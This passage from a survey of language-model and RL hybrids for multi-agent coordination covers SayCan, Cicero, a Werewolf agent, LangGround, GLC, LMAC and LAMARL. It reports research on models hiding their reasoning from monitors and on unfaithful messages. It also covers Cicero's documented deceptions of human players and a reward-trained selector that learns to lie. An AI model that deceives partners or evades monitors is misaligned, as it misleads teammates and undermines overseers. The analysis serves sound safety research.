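- **Key-value caches** hold the stored results that let a model refer back to earlier text. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can carry on as if it had read everything the sender had read.

Text is slow to exchange because the sender has to generate it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it again. If A writes 50 tokens per second, a 200-token report takes four seconds, long enough for a "clear" report from the changing corridor to lose most of its value. Passing a vector or a cache can avoid most of this delay. Sending only the word "clear" would also avoid most of it.

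The argument from accuracy is that text leaves out information. Liu calculates that a token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that many different internal states produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the original state, and that the resulting errors build up over a conversation.

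Neither argument shows that the team will do better. B needs to know whether the corridor is clear, which takes less than one bit, and the rest of A's internal state may be useless to B. A can also put its uncertainty into words, such as "85% likely to be clear". Extra capacity should help more when the useful information is hard to summarise, such as everything an agent has learned from a long document. Liu concludes that latent communication can save time or preserve useful information under favourable conditions. Liu also warns against ranking the systems by their published results, because the models, hardware and baselines differ.

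Latent communication also requires access to the internals of both models, which rules out models available only through a paid API. Passing hidden states or caches usually requires similar models, or extra training to translate between them. Liu recommends latent communication for closely linked agents when speed is critical and no user needs to see the intermediate messages, and text when people must oversee the system or when different organisations' agents have to work together.

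The main drawback of latent messages is that they are hard to inspect. Tests that remove, delay or replace messages still work, but an investigator looking into a robot collision would have to train a decoder before checking whether a message described the corridor correctly or whether the sender kept a promise. A mixed design limits this drawback by using latent messages for intermediate work and requiring text for anything that commits an agent to an irreversible action.

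### Readable and faithful

A message is *readable* if a person can understand it, and *faithful* if it reflects what led to the sender's behaviour. Agent A might write "I checked the camera and the corridor is clear" when the time of day determined its report. This message is readable but not faithful, so a penalty on unusual wording would not correct it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens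 of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to solve problems without written working to better pretraining and some changes in architecture, and finds that RL can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows. A model can develop both abilities and still write excellent English.

Testing for faithfulness therefore requires an intervention. In their arithmetic experiment, Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the original answer fell in every model, so the answers depended on the traces' content. Editing A's logged prompts, as in the test of its camera reports, can check its explanations the same way.

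## Letting a learned value function choose among the language model's proposals

One way to limit drift is to freeze the language model's weights and train a separate component to choose among its proposals. The speaker in the picture game chose among finished captions this way, and the same method works for actions. The language model proposes several actions, and the component, trained on the environment, picks one.

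### Useful and feasible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". Their system, SayCan, has a policy, a short description and a value function for each skill. Given an instruction, it scores every skill in the current state:

score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | state, description).

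The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step of the plan. The second is the value function's estimate of the skill's expected return. This return equals the skill's probability of success if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the harness adds that skill to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the system chooses "done".

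Suppose Robot B has to deliver a box, and Robot A has reported that the corridor is blocked. The language model gives "enter the corridor" a probability of 0.6, since that is how deliveries usually continue, and "wait at the entrance" 0.3. The value function, which receives A's report as part of the state, estimates a success probability of 0.1 for entering and 0.9 for waiting. Entering scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and waiting scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so B waits. If A instead reports "clear" and the value for entering rises to 0.95, entering scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so B enters.

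The product doesn't account for the harm a failure can do, because SayCan assumes only that a failed skill makes no progress. With these numbers, B enters whenever its chance of success is above 0.27/0.6 = 0.45, but given the rewards in the corridor, it should enter only above 0.8. At a chance of 0.6, B would enter and lose 10 on average. Where failures can do serious harm, it is safer to use the language model's probabilities only to shorten the list, then compare the remaining options by expected reward, including the collision penalty.

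Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with Google's PaLM as the language model. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, it did so 81% and 60% of the time. Without the value functions, it planned correctly 67% of the time in the mock kitchen. Adding them therefore halved the failures, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding nearly doubles performance. The value functions helped most on the 11 instructions where the right plan depended on how far the robot had already got, raising the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. The language model was also necessary, since a policy completed none of the tasks when it received the whole instruction directly.

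SayCan was limited mainly by its list of skills. With drawer skills added, it planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only a third of them. The value functions caused 35% of all errors, and SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high value. Skills learned by imitation worked better than those learned by RL, but the value functions came from RL, so some of them estimated the chances of success for a policy other than the one moving the arm.

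A follow-up system fed success reports, scene descriptions and human comments back into the prompt so that the language model could replan after a failed step. Many robots now instead use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, general-purpose models carried over their own notes and code from practice. Neither the vision-language-action models nor these general-purpose models need a fixed list of skills with a value function for each. But dropping the value functions also removes an explicit estimate of whether the next step will work, and the dishwasher results suggest that such an estimate would still be useful.

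### Cicero's plans and messages

Messages are harder to value than robot skills because their effect depends on what someone else does next. Players of the board game Diplomacy face this problem. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that plays the game in ordinary English.

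Cicero starts by predicting what the other players will do. A model that imitates human players reads the board and the conversation and gives a probability to each possible set of orders. A planning algorithm called piKL then shifts these predictions towards orders that would benefit the player concerned. It assumes that each player's policy π maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where τ is the imitation model's prediction and u is the expected value of π, given how the others play. This has the same form as the penalty against language drift, and so has the same kind of solution. The probability of orders *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where Q(*a*) is their value to that player. Each player's policy depends on everyone else's, so the algorithm recomputes them many times and averages the results.

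Suppose Italy promises support, and people who write such a message keep their word 90% of the time. Attacking would be worth 0.2 more to Italy than supporting. The formula gives a 12% probability of attack with λ = 1 and 45% with λ = 0.1. Cicero discounts the promise according to how much Italy would gain by breaking it, without explicitly deciding whether Italy is lying.

The values come from RL in which Cicero plays against itself, again with a penalty for moving away from human play. Without such a penalty, agents can learn conventions that people don't share. An earlier self-play agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

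Planning produces *intents*, which are sets of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's own orders are the ones it currently plans to give. For the other player, it picks whichever of that player's likely sets of orders is best for Cicero. A 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model then writes a message to fit the intent. To train it, the researchers used a model to label human messages with the orders both players would most likely have given if the conversation had ended there. They trained this labelling model only on situations in which the players appeared to be truthful about their orders.

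Experts rated messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither board nor intents | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Board and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Filters then remove many of the remaining bad messages. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter rejects messages that make the intended orders look less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that didn't match the orders, but discarded 24% of all messages. A value filter rejects messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as one that tells a player which territory Cicero is about to attack.

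Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know they were facing an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

### Which promises the coupling supports

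Conditioning messages on intents makes Cicero's statements about its orders for the current turn somewhat credible when it sends them. But Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest one. It does not have to warn players to whom it described an earlier plan.

The conversation has only a small effect on Cicero's own final choice. It picks the orders *a* that maximise

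u(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

with λ = 0.003. If the imitation model gives the promised orders a probability of 0.9 and a surprise attack 0.01, keeping the promise earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. On a scale where 1 means winning the whole game, Cicero would break its word for any gain above about 1.4% of a win. The researchers used a larger λ to predict other players, so Cicero expects the conversation to influence them more than it influences Cicero.

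Cicero's promises about later turns are less grounded in its planning, because the intents behind them come from a model that imitates people rather than from the planner. Cicero also doesn't model how a message will affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so "let's be allies" commits it to very little. Nothing in the design checks statements about anything but orders. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *AI Deception* that Cicero once went offline for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

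For a team meant to cooperate, a simple partial remedy is for the harness to compare each new plan with the promises the agent has already sent, and to require a correction before the agent acts on a change.

### Did Cicero lie?

Cicero's developers presented it as largely honest. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, saying it is "designed to never intentionally backstab". The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, said that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them but sometimes changed its plans later. But Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes a developer named Brown saying that the bot "will strategically leave out information".

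Park and colleagues searched the published game transcripts and found cases they consider worse than a change of plan. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded that sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the agreement with Germany came first. Courthouse News later quoted Park as saying that Cicero had learned to be "a master of deception".

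Cicero could produce such a sequence even though no component is designed to lie. The promise to England concerned a possible later event, and Cicero's intents for such events come from imitating people, who do deceive each other in Diplomacy. The value filter would also tend to block a message that revealed the attack. This explanation is inferred from how Cicero works, and nobody has traced that particular message through the system.

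Part of the dispute is about what counts as deception. Cicero's developers base their defence on what it planned when it wrote a message. Park and colleagues instead ask whether a system regularly produces false beliefs while pursuing some other outcome, which doesn't require human-like intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive by its effects, while accepting that its developers aimed for honesty. The effects are what matter to a teammate deciding whether to rely on a promise.

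*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often Cicero broke its word, which selected transcripts can't show. The study used 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining countries. A program converted messages into game moves and flagged a broken commitment when a player announced one order and gave another. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the talks. An attempt counted as successful if the player then gave an order that someone had suggested and that was not in the original plan.

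| Sender and receiver | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

So Cicero seems to have broken specific commitments less often than people did, which is hard to reconcile with "a master of deception". But only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. The program looked back only one message and couldn't recognise a broken alliance, so it would probably have missed the North Sea example. The two studies are compatible if Cicero was fairly reliable about commitments to single moves and less reliable about longer ones.

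The human players, who knew that an AI was taking part, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions are weak evidence of actual lying, since they correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages between people. By their own labels, about 5% of the messages they sent to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of those they sent to each other. Agents that work with people may therefore receive less honest reports than a human colleague would.

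### How much the talking helped

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but negotiation may have contributed little to those wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent either Cicero's normal messages, only those about game actions, or random messages from old human games.

The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), the researchers concluded that negotiation skill plays little part in Cicero's results.

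That conclusion is well supported for games among copies of Cicero, which share a planner and can predict each other without talking. The experiment didn't remove Cicero's messages from games with people, who may well treat a silent player differently. Still, the persuasion rates support the same conclusion. The planner was good enough for Cicero to win without persuading other players often, so a high win rate is no evidence that a hybrid's messages are useful.

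### A selector that can choose a lie

Diplomacy's rules define the possible orders, but Werewolf has no such list for its most important action, speaking. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the language model write the options during play.

Their version has seven players. Two are Werewolves, who know each other and secretly kill one player each night. One is a Seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and one is a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. The other three are ordinary Villagers. By day, everyone speaks once and the group votes on whom to eliminate. The Villagers' side wins by eliminating both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

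The agent takes three steps:

1. The language model sorts the record into facts, probable truths and probable deceptions, and guesses each player's role.
2. It proposes three different actions or statements, each with its reasoning.
3. A small policy network receives numerical representations of the situation and the three candidates, gives each candidate a probability, and samples one.

RL trains only the small network. Its main reward is +100 for winning and −100 for losing, with small extra rewards for events such as a useful vote.

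One published example shows the candidate statements for a Werewolf who suspects that player 1 is the Seer. In the first, the Werewolf claims to be the Seer and accuses player 1 of being a Werewolf. In the second, it casts vague suspicion on players 2 and 3, and in the third, it says it would rather listen for now. The first is an outright lie, but the reward doesn't penalize lying, so training makes the lie more likely if it wins more games. In another example, the agent spoke last, and because nobody had claimed to be the Seer, it made the claim itself and accused an innocent player.

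Lying is part of Werewolf, so this is the right behaviour for the game. The same method would produce lying in other settings if lying increased the reward. Suppose A earned reward only for its own trips through the corridor. A false "blocked" message would keep B out of the way, and a selector trained on that reward would learn to send it. To prevent this, the expected penalty for a false statement must exceed the expected gain. With rewards of ±100, a lie that raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 10. If a checker catches half of all lies, the penalty for each one caught must be above 20. Removing candidates that contradict the log before the selector chooses avoids the need to set a penalty.

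The selector improved play. Against copies of the full agent, an agent using it won 30% of games on the Villagers' side and 70% as a Werewolf. When the language model chose among its own three candidates instead, the rates fell to 23% and 61%, about the same as when it wrote only one. Proposing more options therefore barely helped without a trained selector. Xu and colleagues attribute this to biases in how language models choose. When asked to play rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 correctly explained that it should pick each option a third of the time, then picked rock far too often.

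Applying the selector to statements as well as votes and night actions added four points for Werewolves and two for Villagers. Xu and colleagues suggest that Werewolves gained more because they need convincing lies, while Villagers can mostly be honest. The explanation is plausible, but both gains are within the margins of error.

Talk mattered a great deal here, unlike in Cicero's self-play games. When the agents on the Villagers' side said nothing, their win rate fell from 30% to 6%. Having the language model write the options during play may also have helped. A comparison agent modelled on Cicero chose from 13 fixed intentions, such as "claim to be the Seer", and won 27% of its games. None of those intentions covered, for example, avoiding the subject when someone accuses a teammate.

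In games with six people, the full agent won 36% on the Villagers' side and 67% as a Werewolf, close to human players' 38% and 66% in the same seat. The selector also worked with language models it had not trained with. Although it had learned from GPT-3.5's candidates, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%. A builder may therefore be able to upgrade the language model without retraining the selector, though testing this first would be wise.

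### Negotiators and game players since 2025

Much of the recent work trains the language model itself to make the strategic choice. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a model to make decisions in Diplomacy, and *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) optimises a Werewolf policy in a latent space of numerical representations of what players might say. Two papers from April 2026 train models to bargain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rewards that a program can check, while *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) covers deals in which a trader lacks some of the other's information. In the two-player games of Huh and Mohapatra, the fine-tuned model talks to its partner and then picks from a list of permitted actions, so one network both proposes and chooses. This removes the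 need for a separate component, but the wording can again drift, and there is no separate value estimate to inspect when a choice looks wrong.

Other systems leave out the trained selector. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides a harness in which any language model can play the full game, including negotiation. After the talks, the model writes a summary that lists the moves it has agreed to and states whether it intends to carry them out. It doesn't see the full conversation again when it gives its orders, so a promise it leaves out of the summary may be lost. A tester can also compare the intentions stated in the summary with the orders, much as with the private plans in the study of broken announcements.

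Cicero's components have also been used to judge agreements. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) samples what players are likely to do if they honour an agreement, then uses Cicero's value model to estimate how good the resulting position is for each of them. A builder could compare this estimate with the value of the best alternative. If a partner would do better by breaking the agreement, the builder needs more than the partner's promise, for example enforcement by the harness.

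### When to let a selector decide

This method suits tasks where the options can be listed, or a language model can write a good short list, and where experience allows a reasonable estimate of each option's value. Choosing a robot's next skill, a route, a bid or one of several prepared messages can meet both conditions, while writing a design document usually meets neither.

The selector can choose only from the options the language model proposes. If each of three candidates has an independent 50% chance of being good, even a perfect selector can choose a good one only 87.5% of the time. Candidates from the same model are often similar, which lowers this percentage. In the Werewolf experiments, a fourth and fifth candidate added much less variety than the second and third, so Xu and colleagues stopped at three.

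A longer list also gives an inaccurate value function more chances to overrate an option. Suppose ten routes are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average 7.7, compared with 4.2 for three routes. Testers should therefore compare the predicted values of the *chosen* options with the actual outcomes, because a value function can be accurate on average and still overrate most of the options it chooses. It also helps to keep "wait" or "ask A again" on every list, so that the selector never has to choose from only bad options.

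Learning the values can take a lot of data. Cicero drew on 125,261 human games, and the Werewolf selector trained for 10 million steps, so a fast simulator matters here too. Even a well-trained selector will sometimes rank a dangerous option first, so a hard limit outside the value function needs to block any action that must never happen.

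## Keeping a learned controller and giving it readable messages

SayCan, Cicero and the Werewolf agent all call a language model while the task is running, which makes them slow. Small MARL policies are fast, but when they learn to communicate from reward alone, people can't read their messages. Another kind of hybrid lets the small policies choose every action and uses language only during development, to shape the messages the agents send each other.

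### LangGround: pulling vectors towards sentences

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, describe a system called LangGround. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 agents play the task through a text interface. Their prompts explain the rules but suggest no strategy for working together. The researchers store each message with the sender's observation and action, which gives a dataset of 1,893 to 2,550 examples per task.
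2. An embedding model turns each message into a vector of 256 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
3. MARL trains small networks on the same task. At each step, an agent produces an action and a message vector, also of 256 numbers, and a learned gate decides whether to send it. The agents receive the average of the vectors, as in CommNet.
4. If the agent's observation and action also occur in the dataset, an extra loss pulls its vector towards the embedding of GPT-4's message.
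5. To read a vector, a program looks up the sentence in the dataset with the closest embedding.

The combined loss is

L = L_RL + λ Σ [1 − cos(c, e)],

where c is the agent's vector, e is the embedding of GPT-4's message, and the sum runs over agents and time steps. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Where the dataset has no matching example, only the reward shapes the vector. If λ is too large, the agents don't learn the task, and if it is too small, their vectors don't line up with language.

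An earlier method, in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), encouraged agents to send messages statistically similar to natural language, but the paper notes that a word could still refer to something quite different from its usual meaning. LangGround's loss is stricter because it compares each vector with a sentence about the same situation. If Robot A sees a crate and waits, its vector moves towards the sentence GPT-4 wrote when it saw a crate and waited. Two robots that swapped "clear" and "blocked" would increase the loss at every matched step.

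This makes the dataset's accuracy important. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4's mistakes don't directly affect how well the small policies do the task. But if GPT-4 wrote "clear" when a crate was in view, the loss would train A to do the same, and the log would mislead anyone reading it.

The main tests used two environments. In Predator Prey, three agents search a 5 × 5 grid for a prey that doesn't move, and all three must reach it within 20 steps. They can see neighbouring cells in one version and only their own cell in the other. In the search-and-rescue task, three agents look for five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needs up to three coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours.

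LangGround's agents did about as well in Predator Prey as agents using aeComm, whose messages are trained to preserve the sender's observation but not to match human language. In the bomb task, LangGround's agents finished in fewer steps than all the alternatives. Adding language didn't reduce performance in these tasks, though each result comes from only three training runs.

### New situations and new partners

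Li and colleagues retrained the agents without placing the prey in four of the cells, then tested them on those cells. The agents still completed the task, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with GPT-4's messages for the same situations. However, the published example for a prey at (1,1) decodes to a sentence that places it at (1,0). A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that a message gives the prey's correct location, which is the detail a teammate needs.

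Coverage also matters, so a builder can't assume that a few hundred sentences will make the whole channel readable. On a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers supplied language examples for only some of the states and measured similarity in the others. Similarity was 0.67 when 75% of states had examples, 0.30 when 50% did, and 0.19 when 25% did.

The test with unfamiliar partners teamed two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent. The harness translated between the trained agents' vectors and GPT-4's sentences. The table gives the average number of steps to finish.

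| Trained agents | Predator Prey, can see neighbouring cells | Predator Prey, can't | Bomb task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| aeComm | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No messages | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround did better than aeComm in two tasks and worse in the third, but each average comes from 24 episodes of widely varying length, and none of the differences exceeds about 1.5 standard errors. Having a channel clearly helped in the harder tasks, since the teams in the middle column ran out of time in every episode without messages. aeComm probably helped because its two trained agents could still understand each other, even though GPT-4 couldn't. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that aligning the vectors with language helps a new partner.

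### GLC: fewer bits

LangGround's messages are readable but far from compact. A message of 256 numbers takes 8,192 bits at 32 bits per number, while a 40-character English sentence takes 320 bits at one byte per character.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, study a trade-off among three properties of a message: its usefulness for the task, how informative it is in general, and its complexity. In their experiments, penalising complexity gave agents vocabularies of about human size while they continued to do well at the task. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, apply the same idea to task performance, readability and bandwidth. Their system, GLC, sends 32 bits per step and has a loss with four parts:

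L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra.

- **L_policy** trains the agents to earn reward.
- **L_align** is a language loss like LangGround's. A small network first turns the symbols into a vector, which the loss then compares with GPT-4's message.
- **L_recon** trains a decoder to recover the sender's internal description of its observation from the symbols, so that they keep as much of it as possible.
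- **L_contra** pulls together messages that different teammates send within five steps of each other in the same episode, and pushes them away from messages in other episodes.

L_contra is meant to give the team a common code, but it could also do harm by making messages alike when they ought to differ, such as when A sees a crate and B sees nothing. Du and colleagues found that a low weight on L_contra worked best in Predator Prey and a moderate one in the bomb task, and that higher weights made both slower.

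The next table gives their comparison of teams that trained together.

| System | Bits per agent per step | Steps, Predator Prey with neighbouring cells visible | Steps, without | Steps, bomb task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| No messages | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC was the fastest in all three tasks. It averaged 14.9 steps in the bomb task, although the same kind of team averaged 18.2 in another of the paper's experiments. GLC's lead over LangGround grew on larger maps. With ten predators and four prey on a 20 × 20 grid, GLC succeeded in 72% of episodes, aeComm in 58% and LangGround in 40%.

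The three goals seem to conflict only partly. In the harder version of Predator Prey, removing the language loss lengthened episodes from an average of 9.1 steps to 10.9, so some alignment with language seems to help the agents learn. Too much slows them down, since doubling the loss's weight from its best value raised the average from 9.6 to 10.2 steps.

Du and colleagues also increase λ_R during training, which they describe as exploring meanings first and compressing later. This schedule cut the total bits per episode from 308 to 279, but only because episodes became shorter; each step still took 32 bits. The size of the code determines the compression, while a larger λ_R puts more weight on preserving information in the symbols.

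GLC's readability scores are slightly higher than LangGround's. In the bomb task, for example, its cosine similarity is 0.84, compared with 0.79. But such small differences are hard to interpret, because GLC's scores use a newly collected set of GPT-4 messages, while Du and colleagues seem to have copied LangGround's scores from the original LangGround paper. The numbers are identical, except that the two Predator Prey rows are swapped.

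### LMAC: a protocol written as code

A language model can also write the protocol itself. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes LMAC, in which the model receives a description of the task and of each number in the agents' observations. It then writes a Python function that selects which numbers to send to whom.

One test is a map in the video game StarCraft II. Ten Banelings, units that attack by exploding, must converge quickly on an enemy called a Roach. A flying scout, the Overseer, can see the Roach, but the Banelings start elsewhere on the map. In the model's first version of the protocol, the Overseer sends every Baneling 14 numbers: the Roach's horizontal and vertical distance from the Overseer, whether the Roach is visible, and 11 that identify the sender. A Baneling can't locate the Roach from these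 numbers if it doesn't know where the Overseer is.

To find such gaps, Bae and colleagues train a separate network, used only for diagnosis, to reconstruct the full state of the game from what one agent has observed and received. For each agent and each number in the state, a reconstruction counts as a success if

(estimate − true value)² ≤ α.

The language model then revises its code twice:

1. **Recovery.** It receives each agent's success rate for each part of the state, with and without messages, and adds information where the rates are low. On the StarCraft map, it added clues to the Overseer's position and recent history.
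2. **Balance.** It receives the variance in success rates between agents and tries to reduce it. Here it added a fixed reference point and the identities of the teammates that each agent could see.

An average can hide the need for the second revision. If ten Banelings locate the Roach 75% of the time on average, they may all locate it 75% of the time, or five may always locate it while the other five do so half the time, in which case the ten will seldom arrive together. But variance is also zero when every agent is equally ignorant, so it makes sense to improve recovery first.

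The success criterion is fairly loose. Most of the StarCraft maps used α = 0.05. With coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, this allows an error of up to √0.05, or about 22% of the scale. A physical robot in a one-lane corridor would need a much stricter threshold.

After the revisions, MARL trains the policies with the finished protocol. On four StarCraft maps that require communication, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first version of the code, 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second. On the Roach map, LMAC won 96% of games and a learned channel called SMS won 56%. Using SMS's messages in LMAC's training system raised SMS's win rate only to 59%, so most of LMAC's advantage came from the content of its messages.

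Sending more information can make agents perform worse. On a map with randomly chosen units, agents that sent each other their entire observations won 18% of games, compared with 62% for agents that sent nothing and 68% for LMAC. The extra numbers probably made it harder for the agents to learn which ones mattered.

Writing and revising the protocol cost about $0.23 in language-model calls per training run, and no language model runs during play. The method needs observations whose numbers have known meanings, so it doesn't yet work directly from camera images. The function receives the whole team's observations, and its format doesn't prevent it from combining two robots' observations in a way neither could alone, so a builder should check that each message uses only data its sender has.

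### Agents that learn to describe what they see

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train small agents with almost the same loss as in pretraining, but add the agent's observation *o*:

L_capt = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | *o*, t₀, …, tₖ₋₁).

Here t₀, t₁ and so on are the words of a correct description of *o*. Hand-written rules supply these descriptions, so the system, called LAMARL, needs no language model. If an agent sees a prey in the upper part of its view, the rules produce "Prey North". A second loss trains the agents to read by matching descriptions with the observations they describe, and RL trains them to act. The vocabularies have 6 to 11 words, and the average message is 1.19 tokens long.

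LAMARL outperformed three learned channels at the end of training in all five test tasks, with seven training runs per method. Part of the benefit came from learning the language rather than from sending messages. In Predator Prey, agents that learned to describe their observations but couldn't communicate did better than agents that had learned no language. Learning to describe the grid probably trained their networks to pick out its relevant features.

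The researchers also formed teams of four from agents that had trained in different runs. LAMARL's success rate fell only moderately and stayed the highest in every mix. With a channel modelled on LangGround, the success rate fell about as much as with an unaligned channel, but the messages had only 4 numbers instead of 256, so this is a weak test of LangGround itself. Compatibility was also easy for LAMARL's agents because they had all learned the same few words from the same rules.

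The drawback is that someone must decide in advance what is worth saying. The rules for Predator Prey, for example, have no word for a blocked path, and an agent can't invent one.

### The four systems compared

None of the four runs a language model while the agents act.

| | LangGround | GLC | LMAC | LAMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the messages | A trained policy | A trained policy | Code written by a language model | A trained policy |
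| What connects them to the environment | Reward, and GPT-4's messages in the same situations | The same, plus reconstruction of the sender's observation | Numbers copied or calculated from observations, chosen to help recover the state | Reward, and correct descriptions from rules |
| What a person can read | The nearest stored sentence | The nearest stored sentence | The code and the value of each field | The message itself |
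| Cost at run time | 8,192 bits per step | 32 bits per step | A short function, a learned encoder and, in one first draft, 14 numbers per message | About one word per message |
| Main result | About level with unaligned channels, and faster in the bomb task | Faster than LangGround in all three tasks | 82.9% average win rate on four StarCraft maps | Ahead of learned channels in five tasks |

The results in the last row come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The environments are also small or simulated, and none of the four studies measured how well people understood the messages or worked with the agents.

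### Does the sentence explain what the receiver does?

In LangGround, looking up the sentence nearest to a message vector always produces fluent English, even if the vector means something else. The lookup also discards the part of the vector at right angles to the sentence's embedding. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, that part is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The receiver's policy still gets that part, and RL can train the policy to respond to it.

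A tester can check for this by replacing a recorded vector with the embedding of its own decoded sentence, scaled to the same length, and rerunning the receiver. Suppose B enters the corridor with probability 0.9 when it receives the embedding of "The corridor is clear". Two logged vectors decode to that sentence, but B enters with probability 0.92 after one and 0.15 after the other. The second vector must contain something that the sentence leaves out, so someone reading the log can't tell why B waited.

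LangGround's published tests don't include this substitution. Its similarity and BLEU scores compare the agents' messages with GPT-4's. BLEU counts the short word sequences two texts share, and "prey at (1,0)" shares most of its sequences with "prey at (1,1)", even though the locations differ. The trials with a GPT-4 partner come closer to testing the substitution because the partner had to act on decoded sentences, but unfamiliar behaviour may also have slowed those teams.

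In GLC, the sentence people read may also fail to match how the receiver uses the message, because one network turns the symbols into the vector that people decode and another prepares the same symbols for the receiver's policy. The language loss trains the symbols and the first network, but doesn't require the second to process them in the same way. Many codes can decode to the same sentence, since 32 bits can distinguish about 4.3 billion messages and the largest of GLC's datasets has 1,874 examples. A tester should collect such codes and check whether the receiver treats them alike.

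With LMAC, a person can see exactly what the sender transmits, but a learned encoder processes the message before it reaches the policy. Removing the loss that discourages this encoder from keeping irrelevant information reduced the average win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%. A person reading the code can tell that the Overseer sent the Roach's position, but not whether a Baneling used it. Changing only that field and watching where the Baneling goes would show whether it did.

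Toquebiau and colleagues did run an intervention of this kind. They put LAMARL agents in an empty grid, inserted messages such as "Prey North" by hand, and calculated

change = p(action with message) / p(action without message) − 1.

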